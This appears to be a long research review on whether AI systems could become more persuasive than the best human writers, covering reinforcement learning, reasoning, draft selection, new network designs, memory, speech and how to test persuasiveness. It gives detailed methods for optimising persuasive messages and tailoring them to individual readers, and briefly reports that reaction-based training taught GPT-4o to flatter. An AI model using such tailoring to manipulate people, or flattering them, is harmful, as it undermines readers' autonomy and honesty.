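Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before or only makes it use its existing ability more reliably. In persuasion, greater reliability would make every message as good as the best of the model's current drafts, which might still be no better than the best human message.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model gets k attempts at a problem and passes if at least one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

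pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose an untrained model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. After training, it solves the first in 80% of its attempts and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem rises from 5.5% to 40% with one attempt, but falls from 96% to 50% with 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models were also already likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. When the researchers read a base model's working on 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in one set, they found at least one valid solution for 24.

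*ProRL* (2025), a study by Nvidia researchers, replied that much longer training on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base model never solved in testing. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how both results could be true. If a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts on average, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise that chance, but it makes the model's answers more alike, so the model can lose rare solutions to other problems. They found that early in training the model began to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

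The paper's own method concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table shows the percentage of problems a 7-billion-parameter model solved on two mathematics tests.

| Training | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 | 96.2 | 7.4 | 53.3 |
| Standard | 77.5 | 93.0 | 10.8 | 46.7 |
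| Concentrated on unsolved problems | 75.6 | 96.6 | 9.9 | 63.3 |

The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to only three more problems solved, because the test has 30 problems. On the other three tests, the method did little more than match the base model at 256 attempts.

*Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found both gains and losses, with standard training losing 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gaining 5.4% that it couldn't. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) examined a small model's internal activity at 13 points during training. The model's score with one attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, but correct steps were no easier to tell from wrong ones in its internal activity at the end than at the start. This supports the view that training changed which answers the model gave more than what it understood, at least for school arithmetic.

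Greater reliability can still produce what looks like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step proof about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50). If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete the proof about 61% of the time.

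Persuasion probably gains less from this effect. One wrong step ruins a proof, but an essay with one weak paragraph can still change minds.

A model can also learn new solutions from a better teacher. Yue and colleagues found that learning to copy a stronger model's reasoning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that combining a teacher's guidance with reinforcement learning improved results at both 1 and 256 attempts. This can help a weak persuader catch up, but no existing teacher writes better than the best human.

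### Does reasoning help with human readers?

A model could use long reasoning before writing to recall facts, anticipate objections or drop a weak argument. But the training for this reasoning rewarded correct answers rather than readers' reactions, so the skill may not carry over to persuasion. Researchers could test this by having the same model write messages with reasoning on and off, then measuring how much each set changes people's views, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

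Comparisons between different models show no large benefit from reasoning. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, Grok 4, which reasons before it answers, raised support on the immigration question by 18.8 percentage points. GPT-4.1, which answers directly, raised it by 19.0. On the minimum wage, the increases were 12.7 points for Grok 4 and 11.7 for GPT-4.1. With standard errors of just over one point, the two models were about level. But they come from different companies, and the many other differences between them could hide a benefit from reasoning.

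The models that beat expert debaters in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues replied in under a second. Long reasoning takes many seconds or minutes, so they probably did little of it. Reasoning is unlikely to explain their lead, and more of it may make models more persuasive than they were in those experiments.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a task that requires planning. The persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular policy proposal out of three. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development, and the listener doesn't know four of the nine effects. If the persuader reveals all four, the listener chooses a different proposal, so the persuader has to reveal two specific effects and withhold others.

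o3 did very well at persuading a rational computer program when o3 could see what the program knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking questions. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. When the listeners were people, o3 outperformed human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see the listeners' knowledge and preferences. A model can apparently persuade people without planning well. Models newer than o3, which dates from 2025, may plan better, but this result gives little reason to expect that planning alone would make them much more persuasive.

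Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, switched reasoning on and off, but their audience was language models. One model tried to talk another out of a correct answer to a factual question. When the persuader used hidden reasoning, its success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3-32B, but rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning may have introduced conflicting points into the argument, which seems plausible because the persuader was defending a wrong answer.

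Showing the working to the other model raised the success rate by 21 points on average, but the quality of the reasoning wasn't the main cause. In a further test, the researchers replaced the working with other text:

| What the persuader sent with its argument | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own working | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
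| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's working on the same question | 32.4% |

Few people would find an argument more convincing because random text came with it, so these results are better evidence of the weaknesses of simulated readers than of the effects of reasoning. They also show that a persuader trained with such readers might learn to write more and repeat itself.

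### Is writing too hard to check?

Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Bits In, Bits Out* that writing shows what AI will do to other intellectual work. Six years after GPT-3, Hoel finds no equivalent in writing of "move 37", the surprising move that showed AlphaGo's creativity in Go. Hoel cites a study of Amazon data which found that, judging by the number of ratings, the average book had become worse since 2022, while the top 1,000 in each category had improved somewhat and the top 100 had not changed. On this view, language models help people produce more but add little to the best work. Hoel expected the same in mathematics, with the 100 best papers of 2030 looking much like those of 2020.

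One reader of the essay offered a different explanation in the comments on The Intrinsic Perspective. The reader said that developers can train models well on skills that a computer can check, such as proving a theorem in a formal language, but that these methods don't extend to skills that are hard to check, such as writing good prose. Another reader made a similar point about mathematics and software. Hoel replied that mathematics was "no different from writing", and that mathematicians were only going through what writers had already experienced.

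AI's solutions to famous open problems count heavily against Hoel's forecast for mathematics, but they strengthen the first reader's argument, because mathematics has advanced as we would expect in a field where results are easy to check. The book data are weaker evidence because they reflect what people published with the tools available, and the number of ratings measures popularity as well as quality.

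Models can reach human-level expertise at some skills that are hard to check, though the reader said they could not. Expert judges preferred fine-tuned models' literary imitations to those of trained writers, and models have beaten elite debaters in text conversations. Persuasion is also easier to check than literary merit, because researchers can ask people for their opinions before and after they read. But each check is noisy and costs money, whereas a proof checker gives a definite answer almost for free.

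### Choosing among drafts

The same difference limits what search can do. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a persuader has to choose which draft to send. In Yue and colleagues' results, the base model solved over 40 percentage points more problems with 256 attempts than the trained models did with one, but this is only useful to someone who can tell which answer is right.

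Best-of-n selection leaves the choice to a reward model. If scores and true effects both follow bell curves, the expected gain over a randomly chosen draft is

gain = ρ × σ × m(n).

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the drafts' true effects, and σ is the standard deviation of those effects, in points. The last term, m(n), is how many standard deviations above average the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies, on average. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The formula includes ρ because a high score is partly luck. With ρ = 0.3, a draft that scores 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true effect only 0.6 standard deviations above average.

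| Drafts | ρ = 0.3, σ = 2 | ρ = 0.6, σ = 2 | ρ = 0.3, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.0 points | 2.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |

Improving the judge helps much more than writing extra drafts. Doubling the correlation between the judge's scores and true effect doubles the gain, while going from 12 drafts to 1,000 takes 83 times as much writing to achieve about the same increase. With the weaker judge, most of the potential gain from 1,000 drafts is lost. The best draft would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average in true effect, but its expected score would be only about 1.0 standard deviation above average, and roughly 165 of the other drafts would score higher than that.

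Real readers can be a better judge. Suppose a campaign shows each of 12 drafts to 100 people, whose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points. Each draft's measured effect then has a standard error of 2 points, as large as the spread in the drafts' true effects. The correlation between measured and true effects is therefore about 0.71, and picking the draft with the highest measured effect has an expected gain of 2.3 points. At $2.50 a reader, the test costs $3,000 and gains more than using the weaker judge to choose among 1,000 drafts. It suits a static message for a large audience, but not a conversation, where the next reply has to be ready within seconds.

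Even the best judge can add little by choosing among drafts that are about equally persuasive. A spread of 2 points may be too high for drafts from a single model. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that human persuaders within the same group differed by a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. If drafts varied that little, choosing from 12 with a judge whose ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with persuasiveness would add about a third of a point.

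Training for reliability can make this worse, because it makes a model favor its usual answers. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that losing rare correct answers makes a model less useful for search, even when its first attempts improve. In persuasion, a model might lose an unusual argument that suits one kind of reader. In the *Levers* experiments, the gain from selecting among drafts was about 70% smaller for commercial models than for open models, after adjusting for the number of drafts. This fits the pattern, though it could mean that the drafts varied less, that the judge was worse at ranking them, or both.

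Variety can therefore be worth some loss in average quality. Suppose asking for very different approaches raises the spread from 0.5 to 2 points but lowers average persuasiveness by half a point. With 12 drafts and a correlation of 0.3, selection would add 1.0 point instead of 0.2, so the chosen draft would still be about a quarter of a point better than one chosen without asking for variety.

The formula probably overstates the gain from very large searches, because these searches, like long training, are likely to find the texts that the judge overrates most.

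Selecting for persuasion also doesn't favour accuracy. In the experiments with expert humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. A judge trained on readers' reactions would therefore learn little about which drafts are true. Facts are easier to check than persuasiveness, though, so a model could use some of its reasoning time to look up each claim and reject drafts that fail, but developers would have to add this check deliberately.

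### Revising and planning ahead

Revision can combine the best parts of several drafts, unlike choosing among finished drafts. Suppose an essay has ten paragraphs whose effects are independent and add up. If the whole essay's effect has a spread of 2 points, each paragraph's effect has a spread of 2/√10, or about 0.63. Choosing the best of 12 versions of each paragraph, using scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with the actual effects, adds about 0.31 points per paragraph, or 3.1 in total. Choosing among 12 whole essays with the same correlation adds 1.0, and the model writes the same amount of text either way.

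This calculation assumes that the judge can rate a paragraph as accurately as a whole essay, which is doubtful, because readers' opinions are usually measured only at the end. A paragraph's effect also depends on what surrounds it, so ten paragraphs that each work well as an opening would not make a good essay. The method does suit conversation, where a system can choose the best draft of each reply. This may partly explain why selection worked as well as it did for the open models in *Levers*.

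Models usually revise by criticising their own draft and rewriting it. In mathematics, a checker can show that a particular step fails, and the model can repair it. In persuasion, the criticism is another guess, usually with the same blind spots as the draft. Hoel writes that when models work alone, their first drafts are often better than their last. This is one writer's impression, but we would expect it if the critic can't reliably tell whether a change is an improvement. A safer method is to keep the original draft and replace it only when a separate judge, ideally one trained on people's reactions, rates the revision higher.

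To plan ahead, a system needs a way to predict the listener's reactions as well as a judge. Looking three exchanges ahead, with five possible replies and four possible reactions to each, means considering 20³ = 8,000 conversations. Computers can handle that many, but predicting the reactions accurately is harder. A system that picks the right reaction 70% of the time gets all three right only 34% of the time. A Go program doesn't have this problem because the rules determine exactly what the board will look like after each move.

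Planning should help most when the order of moves matters, as in a negotiation where the persuader has to learn what the other side wants before making an offer. It seems likely to help less in the political conversations that researchers have tested. *Levers* found that telling models about the listener added less than half a point on average, so using several exchanges to find out the same things would achieve little. Each question would also take up a turn that the model could have used to give the listener more facts.

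## Would a different kind of network persuade better?

Nobody has shown that a different kind of network persuades people better than a transformer that costs the same to train. Most arguments for a different network start from something transformers do badly and skilled human persuaders do well.

A transformer writes from left to right and can't change a token it has already written. It computes each token with a fixed stack of layers, perhaps 20 in a small model and over 100 in a large one, so it does about as much computation for "the" as for a word that is crucial to an argument. It can do more computation only by writing more tokens, as reasoning models do. Because its parameters stay fixed after training, information about a reader is lost when the conversation ends unless software saves it as text.

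### The same text sets the same target

A new network doesn't change what pre-training rewards. Averaged over human text, the penalty for each token, −log p, comes to

average penalty = H + KL.

H measures how unpredictable human writing is and is the same for every network. KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of human writing and is zero only if the two match exactly. Two networks of different designs that learned the same text perfectly would write the same things equally often, so they would have the same imitation ceiling.

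Network design matters because real models are imperfect. Each network learns some things more easily than others, so with the same amount of compute, one might write more coherent essays and another might store more facts. A new network might also be a better starting point for training on readers' reactions, since that training can only reinforce texts the model produces. But developers would still have to collect those reactions, whichever network they use.

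### Diffusion: refining a whole passage

Diffusion language models don't have to write in order. In a common version, developers hide a random share of the tokens in a passage and train the network to fill them in. To write, the model starts with everything hidden and fills in the passage over several steps, usually beginning with the tokens it is most confident about. Google's DiffusionGemma, announced in June (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*), starts with 256 random placeholder tokens and refines them together. Inception, a start-up that sells diffusion models, compares the process to an editor revising an entire draft at once, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

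This could help with openings. A speech may begin with a story whose point only becomes clear in the last line. A left-to-right model has to write the story before the last line, while a diffusion model could write the last line first and fit the story to it.

In principle, though, a left-to-right model can match openings to endings just as well. Suppose that half of all essays on a tax open with a story, and that 80% of those end with an appeal to the reader. A left-to-right model that has learned this pattern opens half its essays with a story and ends 80% of those with an appeal, so 40% of its essays have both. A model that had learned the same pattern but chose the ending first would also include both in 40% of its essays. The order does affect how hard the pattern is to learn. A user can also tell a left-to-right model to write the ending first and then move it to the end.

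Diffusion models also take more compute to train. A widely cited estimate was 16 times as much as a left-to-right model needs to predict text equally well. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked this estimate by training about 1,700 models. It found that part of the gap came from scoring diffusion models as if they filled in tokens in random order, which they don't do in practice. It also tested newer designs that write blocks of text from left to right and use diffusion only within each block.

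| Tokens refined together | Training compute needed to match a left-to-right model |
|---|---|
| The whole text | 12.8 times |
| 32 | 7.8 times |
| 16 | 6.3 times |
| 8 | 4.6 times |
| 4 | 3.0 times |

The block figures are for the design that needed the least compute of those tested. Smaller blocks reduce both the penalty and the supposed advantage for persuasion. A block of 32 tokens is about 24 words, enough to fit the start of a sentence to its end but not the start of an essay to its conclusion. According to Wang, He and colleagues, nearly all of today's large diffusion models use blocks of 4 to 32 tokens. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, about 190 words, which would cover a short static message.

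Among the open models in *Levers*, ten times the compute added 1.83 points of persuasion. If a diffusion model's persuasiveness depends on how well it predicts text, one that refines the whole text together would start roughly 2 points behind a transformer trained on the same budget (1.83 × log₁₀ 12.8 ≈ 2.0). Better-fitted openings would have to make up that difference before the diffusion model could persuade better than the transformer.

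The systems released so far compete mainly on speed. The Decoder reports in *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise* that, in Google's own tests, DiffusionGemma wrote 1,107 tokens a second, compared with 303 for an ordinary Gemma 4 model of the same size, but scored lower on all six quality tests. The Decoder considers it best suited to tasks such as inserting text into an existing draft. Inception reports in *Diffusion at Scale* that its Mercury 3 matches or beats GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are other companies' fast models rather than their strongest. These benchmarks cover subjects such as science and programming, not persuasive writing.

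Readers wouldn't notice the extra speed, because even 303 tokens a second is far faster than anyone reads. But a persuader could use it to write more drafts and choose the best. In the time an ordinary model takes to write 12 drafts, one that is 3.65 times as fast could write about 44. Suppose the drafts' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge choosing among them gives scores that have a correlation of 0.3 with those effects. Choosing from 44 drafts instead of 12 would then add about a third of a point. The lower quality of each draft could easily cancel out that gain.

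Diffusion may have a more useful advantage when training text is scarce. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) trained hundreds of models on repeated passes through the same limited text. Left-to-right models did better at first but soon stopped improving, while diffusion models kept learning and eventually overtook them. Very few texts come with a record of how much they changed readers' views, so a diffusion model might learn more from them than a left-to-right model would. But the experiments tested language prediction and general language tasks, so they don't show whether the advantage extends to learning from people's reactions.

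A developer can also convert an existing model. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning a Gemma 4 model to write by diffusion, then using reinforcement learning to improve quality and speed. Because changing how a model writes doesn't always require pre-training from scratch, developers could try training a diffusion model on readers' reactions with fairly little compute. No published experiment seems to have measured how well any diffusion model persuades people.

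### Looping: more computation without more words

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times to produce each token. For example, a network with eight layers might run the first two once, the middle four four times and the last two once. It uses as much computation per token as an ordinary 20-layer network but has far fewer parameters. Developers can also add loops to increase the computation per token. A related approach, latent reasoning, replaces some or all of the written intermediate steps with lists of numbers that are fed back into the network (*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, 2026).

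A model might use these loops to weigh several objections before committing to a persuasive sentence. But reasoning models can already do this in writing, and there is little sign so far that it makes them more persuasive. Doing it silently would save words but not necessarily time, because each loop also takes computation.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured what looping gains at equal compute, using 116 training runs. They gave each network an effective size:

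effective parameters = N_once + r^φ × N_rec.

N_once is the number of parameters the network uses once per token, N_rec is the number inside the loop, and r is how many times the loop runs. If φ were 1, running a layer again would help as much as adding a new one, and if it were 0, the extra runs would achieve nothing. The measured value of φ was 0.46. With four loops, the looped layers perform like ordinary layers with about 1.9 times as many parameters (4^0.46 ≈ 1.9), but they take four times as much computation. In one example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion.

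The gap did not close when Schwethelm and colleagues trained a larger pair of models with about 20 times the compute of their biggest earlier runs. Changing how information passes between loops raised φ to 0.65, so better designs may reduce the penalty. *CHASE* (2026) found a similar pattern with two kinds of network. At equal compute, ordinary models with 24 separate layers predicted text best, but looped models were competitive on practical tasks and sometimes did better.

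Looping helps most with reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues report that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models did worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combined looping with diffusion in a small model for school mathematics. The model matched the final accuracy of an unlooped model of the same size with 43% of the training compute, and its score rose by up to 8.5 points. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that more loops usually improved benchmark scores, though not at every model size, and that larger models did better with or without loops.

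A looped model would give up some knowledge for better reasoning. That looks like a poor trade for persuasion in conversation, where the number of facts a model supplies predicts its success and planning seems to add little. It might suit a negotiation or a long essay that needs a consistent argument, but the evidence for that comes from arithmetic and logic. There seems to be no published test of how well either looped or diffusion models persuade people.

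### Memory: learning about one reader

Memory is a better answer to the argument about a shared target, because it changes the information the persuader has. Suppose an argument about cost moves half of all readers by 8 points and the other half by 2, while an argument about fairness does the reverse. A writer who can't tell the two groups apart averages 5 points with either argument, or 6 if they write 20% more persuasively. A writer with no extra skill who can tell them apart averages 8, by giving each reader the argument that works better on them.

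So far, telling models about the reader has added less than half a point on average. Either real readers differ less than in this example, or their age, party and stated opinions don't reveal the differences that matter. A record of which arguments had moved a person before might reveal more.

Most current memory systems don't change the network. Software saves a summary of each conversation and puts it in the prompt for the next one. Including whole conversations is becoming easy too. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, an unrestricted model wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, or about 2,500 tokens. Mercury 3 can take in a million tokens at once, enough for roughly a year of daily conversations of that length.

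Working out what persuades one person is harder than remembering what they said. Suppose one style of argument moves a particular reader by 3 points more than another, but the results of single conversations with that reader vary by 15 points. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference, a persuader would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 3² ≈ 390 conversations in each style.

At one conversation a day, that would take more than two years, and the reader's opinions would change in the meantime. The persuader could learn faster by combining this reader's record with those of similar readers, but it would then depend mostly on other people's data, as a reward model does.

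*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few experiments on how a chatbot's memory affects people over several days. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. In one group the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, in another it received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and in the third it received no information about the person. In all three groups, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice as the days passed. Neither form of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot than those in the third group did.

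After the first day, people in both personalised groups reported being less willing to follow the advice, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know too much too soon. But on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, only instructions to personalise its replies, so those instructions may have caused the drop.

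One result does favour memory. The number of personal details people revealed rose faster from day to day when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This finding was exploratory, and the difference in the average number revealed wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If the result holds up, memory would help a persuader gather new information as well as keep what it has. However, Akbulut and colleagues studied advice that people had asked for, not attempts to change their opinions.

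Repeated conversations have had little effect on firmly held views. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italians discussed the same topic with the same model once a week for four weeks. Their convictions mostly did not change, though people who trusted language models more were more likely to report a change of mind. The researchers designed the conversations to encourage reflection, and early on the software offered people ready-made ways to challenge the model, so the study did not test how much a model can persuade over time. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion also found almost no change, but the subject seldom came up.

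Some systems already remember what has worked on a particular person. *MERIT* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that sells car insurance over a simulated ten years and records each customer's trust, past concessions and responses to different approaches. But the customers were 60 invented characters whose replies came mostly from language models, so the results don't show whether the method works on real customers.

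A more radical proposal is for the network itself to keep learning after release. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build models that learn from their own experience rather than from human data. According to the news site Transformer, the company has no product and probably won't for some time. For a persuader, that experience would be people's reactions, so the network would in effect be training on its own users. Like other training on reactions, this could take it beyond imitation, but could also teach it to flatter, as GPT-4o did. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a system becomes more persuasive to one person over several months.

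### Speech and video: new channels

In a spoken conversation, the listener hears the persuader's tone, pace and emphasis, and the persuader hears hesitation or irritation that typed words may hide. A common design for talking chatbots loses much of this, because one program turns the person's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud. A network with native speech takes in and produces sound directly, so it could in principle respond to how someone said something.

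People also reveal more when they talk than when they type. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) analysed 252 interviews conducted by an AI and found that spoken answers contained 236% more words than typed ones. They covered only 28% more themes, so most of the extra words added detail or repetition rather than new subjects. A persuader might still learn something useful from the extra detail. However, 55% of the participants said they would rather type.

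Speech puts the persuader at a disadvantage because it is slower than reading. An unrestricted model's 1,900 words would take almost 13 minutes to say at 150 words a minute. The conversations in the experiments with expert humans typically lasted 14 minutes, so the other person would have had about a minute to speak. If the models' lead came from supplying more information, speech would remove much of that lead unless tone and voice made up for the loss.

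Researchers have tested AI speech on people, but mostly without comparing it directly with text. In the largest of these experiments, Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI agents phone about 4,300 American adults and argue about spending on national defence or on aid to the poor. *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more persuasive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that male-sounding and female-sounding voices showed no meaningful difference in persuasiveness overall. Both kinds of agent had the same written instructions, so the test largely separated the effect of the voice from the effect of the argument. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, adds that female-sounding voices did worse when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes. A voice can therefore matter in particular cases, but the experiment doesn't show whether a phone call persuades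 better than a typed conversation.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues tested both text and audio. In both, GPT-5 changed people's beliefs significantly more than a control conversation did, but only 24 people took part in the audio version, far too few to detect a modest difference between text and audio. The audio version also used separate transcription and speech programs, and participants could read a transcript, so it didn't test native speech.

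The existing direct comparisons are small or measure something other than persuasion. *Future You* (2025) let people talk to an AI version of their future selves by text, by voice or through an animated figure. Scores on its hope scale rose by 0.33 with text and by 0.37 with each of the other two, and no channel had a clear advantage. Hope about one's own future is very different from an opinion on a tax, and people may resist a message they disagree with more than one about their own goals.

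Research on fraud also suggests that the words matter more than a lifelike voice. *The script, not the voice, is what makes AI voice phishing work* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an experiment in which 4,100 American adults heard recordings of scam calls by six commercial voice systems and by people. For each step up in how persuasive a caller seemed, the odds that the listener would comply were 2.58 times as high. How human the voice sounded made no difference after controlling for the other ratings. But someone who is ready to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive, so this doesn't prove that the script was responsible. Listeners also judged somebody else's call, without the pressure of being on the phone themselves.

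There is some evidence that the right voice can make a speaker more persuasive. In *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (Nautilus, 2026), marketing researcher Kimberly Hyun says that voices similar to our own are more persuasive. She and her colleagues compared the voices of entrepreneurs and investors on the television programme *Shark Tank*, and measured how close the voices in Kickstarter pitches were to the average human voice. People who sound alike may also share a background or an accent, which could explain part of the result. But AI can copy a voice from a few seconds of sound, so a speaking system could match its voice to each listener, which no human persuader could do.

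In the available comparison with video, text chatbots persuaded more people than the professional campaign advertisements that Chen and colleagues tested, though the advertisements couldn't answer questions. A live AI figure could combine conversation with a face and gestures, but there seems to be no published test of whether it changes more political opinions than the same words in text. The sources that compare channels also don't match the systems by training compute, so even a clear advantage for speech or video might be partly due to a larger or better-trained model.

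### World models: predicting the reader

World models predict how a situation will change, often from video rather than text. Yann LeCun's version, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), makes compressed predictions that leave out details that don't matter. A system that plans actions could use it to simulate possible moves before making one. Transformer reports that a robot using V-JEPA 2, Meta's model based on this design, followed commands to move specific objects it hadn't seen before.

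Training a model to predict how situations develop changes the training target more than the other network changes discussed here. Such a model doesn't need to imitate what a person would write. If the situation included a reader's beliefs, a persuader could use the model's predictions to choose among messages, and those predictions wouldn't be limited by any writer's skill.

The case for using world models to persuade currently rests on an analogy between moving an object and changing a mind. A camera can record where a cup ends up, but not whether someone watching an argument now believes it. Companies building world models want first-person videos of everyday tasks, and some pay people to film themselves cooking or doing laundry. A model trained on these videos might learn a great deal about household objects without learning which argument for a tax works on a sceptical reader.

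The technology is also at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion but has no plans yet to earn revenue. A JEPA model discards detail, but a persuader has to choose exact words, so the model would probably need a language model to write for it. The world model would then serve as a reward model or a simulated reader.

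Language models may already contain partial world models. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello developed an internal picture of the board. In another study, a model gave nearly perfect driving directions for New York even though its internal map was full of impossible routes. A language model might similarly predict many replies correctly without an accurate picture of how people change their minds.

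The closest thing so far to a world model of a reader is the simulated listener that Moore, Goodman and colleagues built, which updates a small network of related beliefs after every message. The updating matters, because merely describing the network in an ordinary language model's prompt did not make its replies more human-like. A language model acting as judge rated the replies 64.2 out of 100 with the description and 64.7 without it. It rated replies from the version that updated the beliefs much higher.

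This supports the idea that a separate model of the reader's mind can add something that a prompt doesn't. But the researchers used the system to imitate listeners, not to help a persuader choose its words. They also built it from language models and a small network of probabilities, without a new kind of neural network or any training on video. Making it accurate for many subjects would require records of what people believed before and after each message, which a reward model also needs.

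## How can one test whether a proposed change would work?

Before testing a change, researchers should ask what currently limits the model's persuasiveness and whether the change addresses that limit. A persuader may lack relevant facts, records of how readers reacted to earlier messages, the judgement to pick the best of several drafts, or access to readers. Most proposals address only one of these. Training on readers' reactions supplies feedback and a better reward model improves judgement, but neither makes people open a message from a stranger. A network that refines a whole passage at once doesn't directly supply any of the four, so anyone who expects it to persuade better has to explain how it would.

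An explanation of how a change works also predicts where a gain should appear. If the change works by giving the model more facts, the gain should be largest on subjects the old version knew little about, and it should shrink when both versions are limited to five claims per message. If the change improves judgement, most of the gain should remain under that limit. A gain that appears only where the explanation doesn't predict one probably has another cause.

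### The comparison

The basic experiment compares a model with and without the change. Both versions write about the same issues, and researchers randomly assign each reader a message by one of the versions, a message by a human writer, or an unrelated text.

| Condition | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| The same base model in both versions | The change works, when the gain came from a newer or better-trained model |
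| Equal compute, in training and in writing | A new design works, when extra compute would have done as much |
| Equal length and claim density | The writing is better, when there is only more information |
| Equal work on each version's prompt | The model is better, when it only had better instructions |
| Issues that neither version met in training | The model has a general skill, when it has learned which arguments work on a few issues |
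| Human readers | The text persuades people, when it only persuades other models |
| The strongest available human writers | The model is superhuman, when it only beats average writers |
| A follow-up months later | The change of mind lasts, when it fades within weeks |
| A check of every factual claim | The gain is free, when it came at the cost of accuracy |

A comparison at equal compute has to count the compute used to generate text as well as the compute used in training. If the new version writes 12 drafts and keeps the best, the old version should do the same, unless the drafts are the change being tested. In the *Levers* experiments, ten times the training compute added 1.59 points, so a change that doubles training compute needs to add more than about half a point to beat scaling.

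Researchers should limit the length and number of claims before the models write, as they did when they held models to human length and speed. Correcting for length afterwards is weaker, because long and short messages usually differ in other ways. But if a change lets a model supply more true facts, holding the number of claims equal can hide that benefit, so the experiment should also test the model with and without the change when no limits apply.

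Finding strong human writers is harder than setting a word limit. For its 2024 comparison, Anthropic asked three randomly assigned participants to write about 250 words on each claim and offered a bonus to the most persuasive author. It acknowledged that experts might have done better. A stricter test would choose writers by how much their earlier messages had changed readers' views, then use only their new messages, because the winners of a single round are partly lucky. If the model's side tests drafts on readers before choosing one, the human side should be able to do the same.

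Readers who leave early can also distort the result. If people who dislike a long message quit before rating it, the message will look more persuasive than it was. In two experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, slightly more people dropped out of conversations with humans than of conversations with models. The researchers checked the effect using Lee bounds, a method that discards the most favourable answers from the group with fewer dropouts until both groups have lost the same share of people. The models were still more persuasive.

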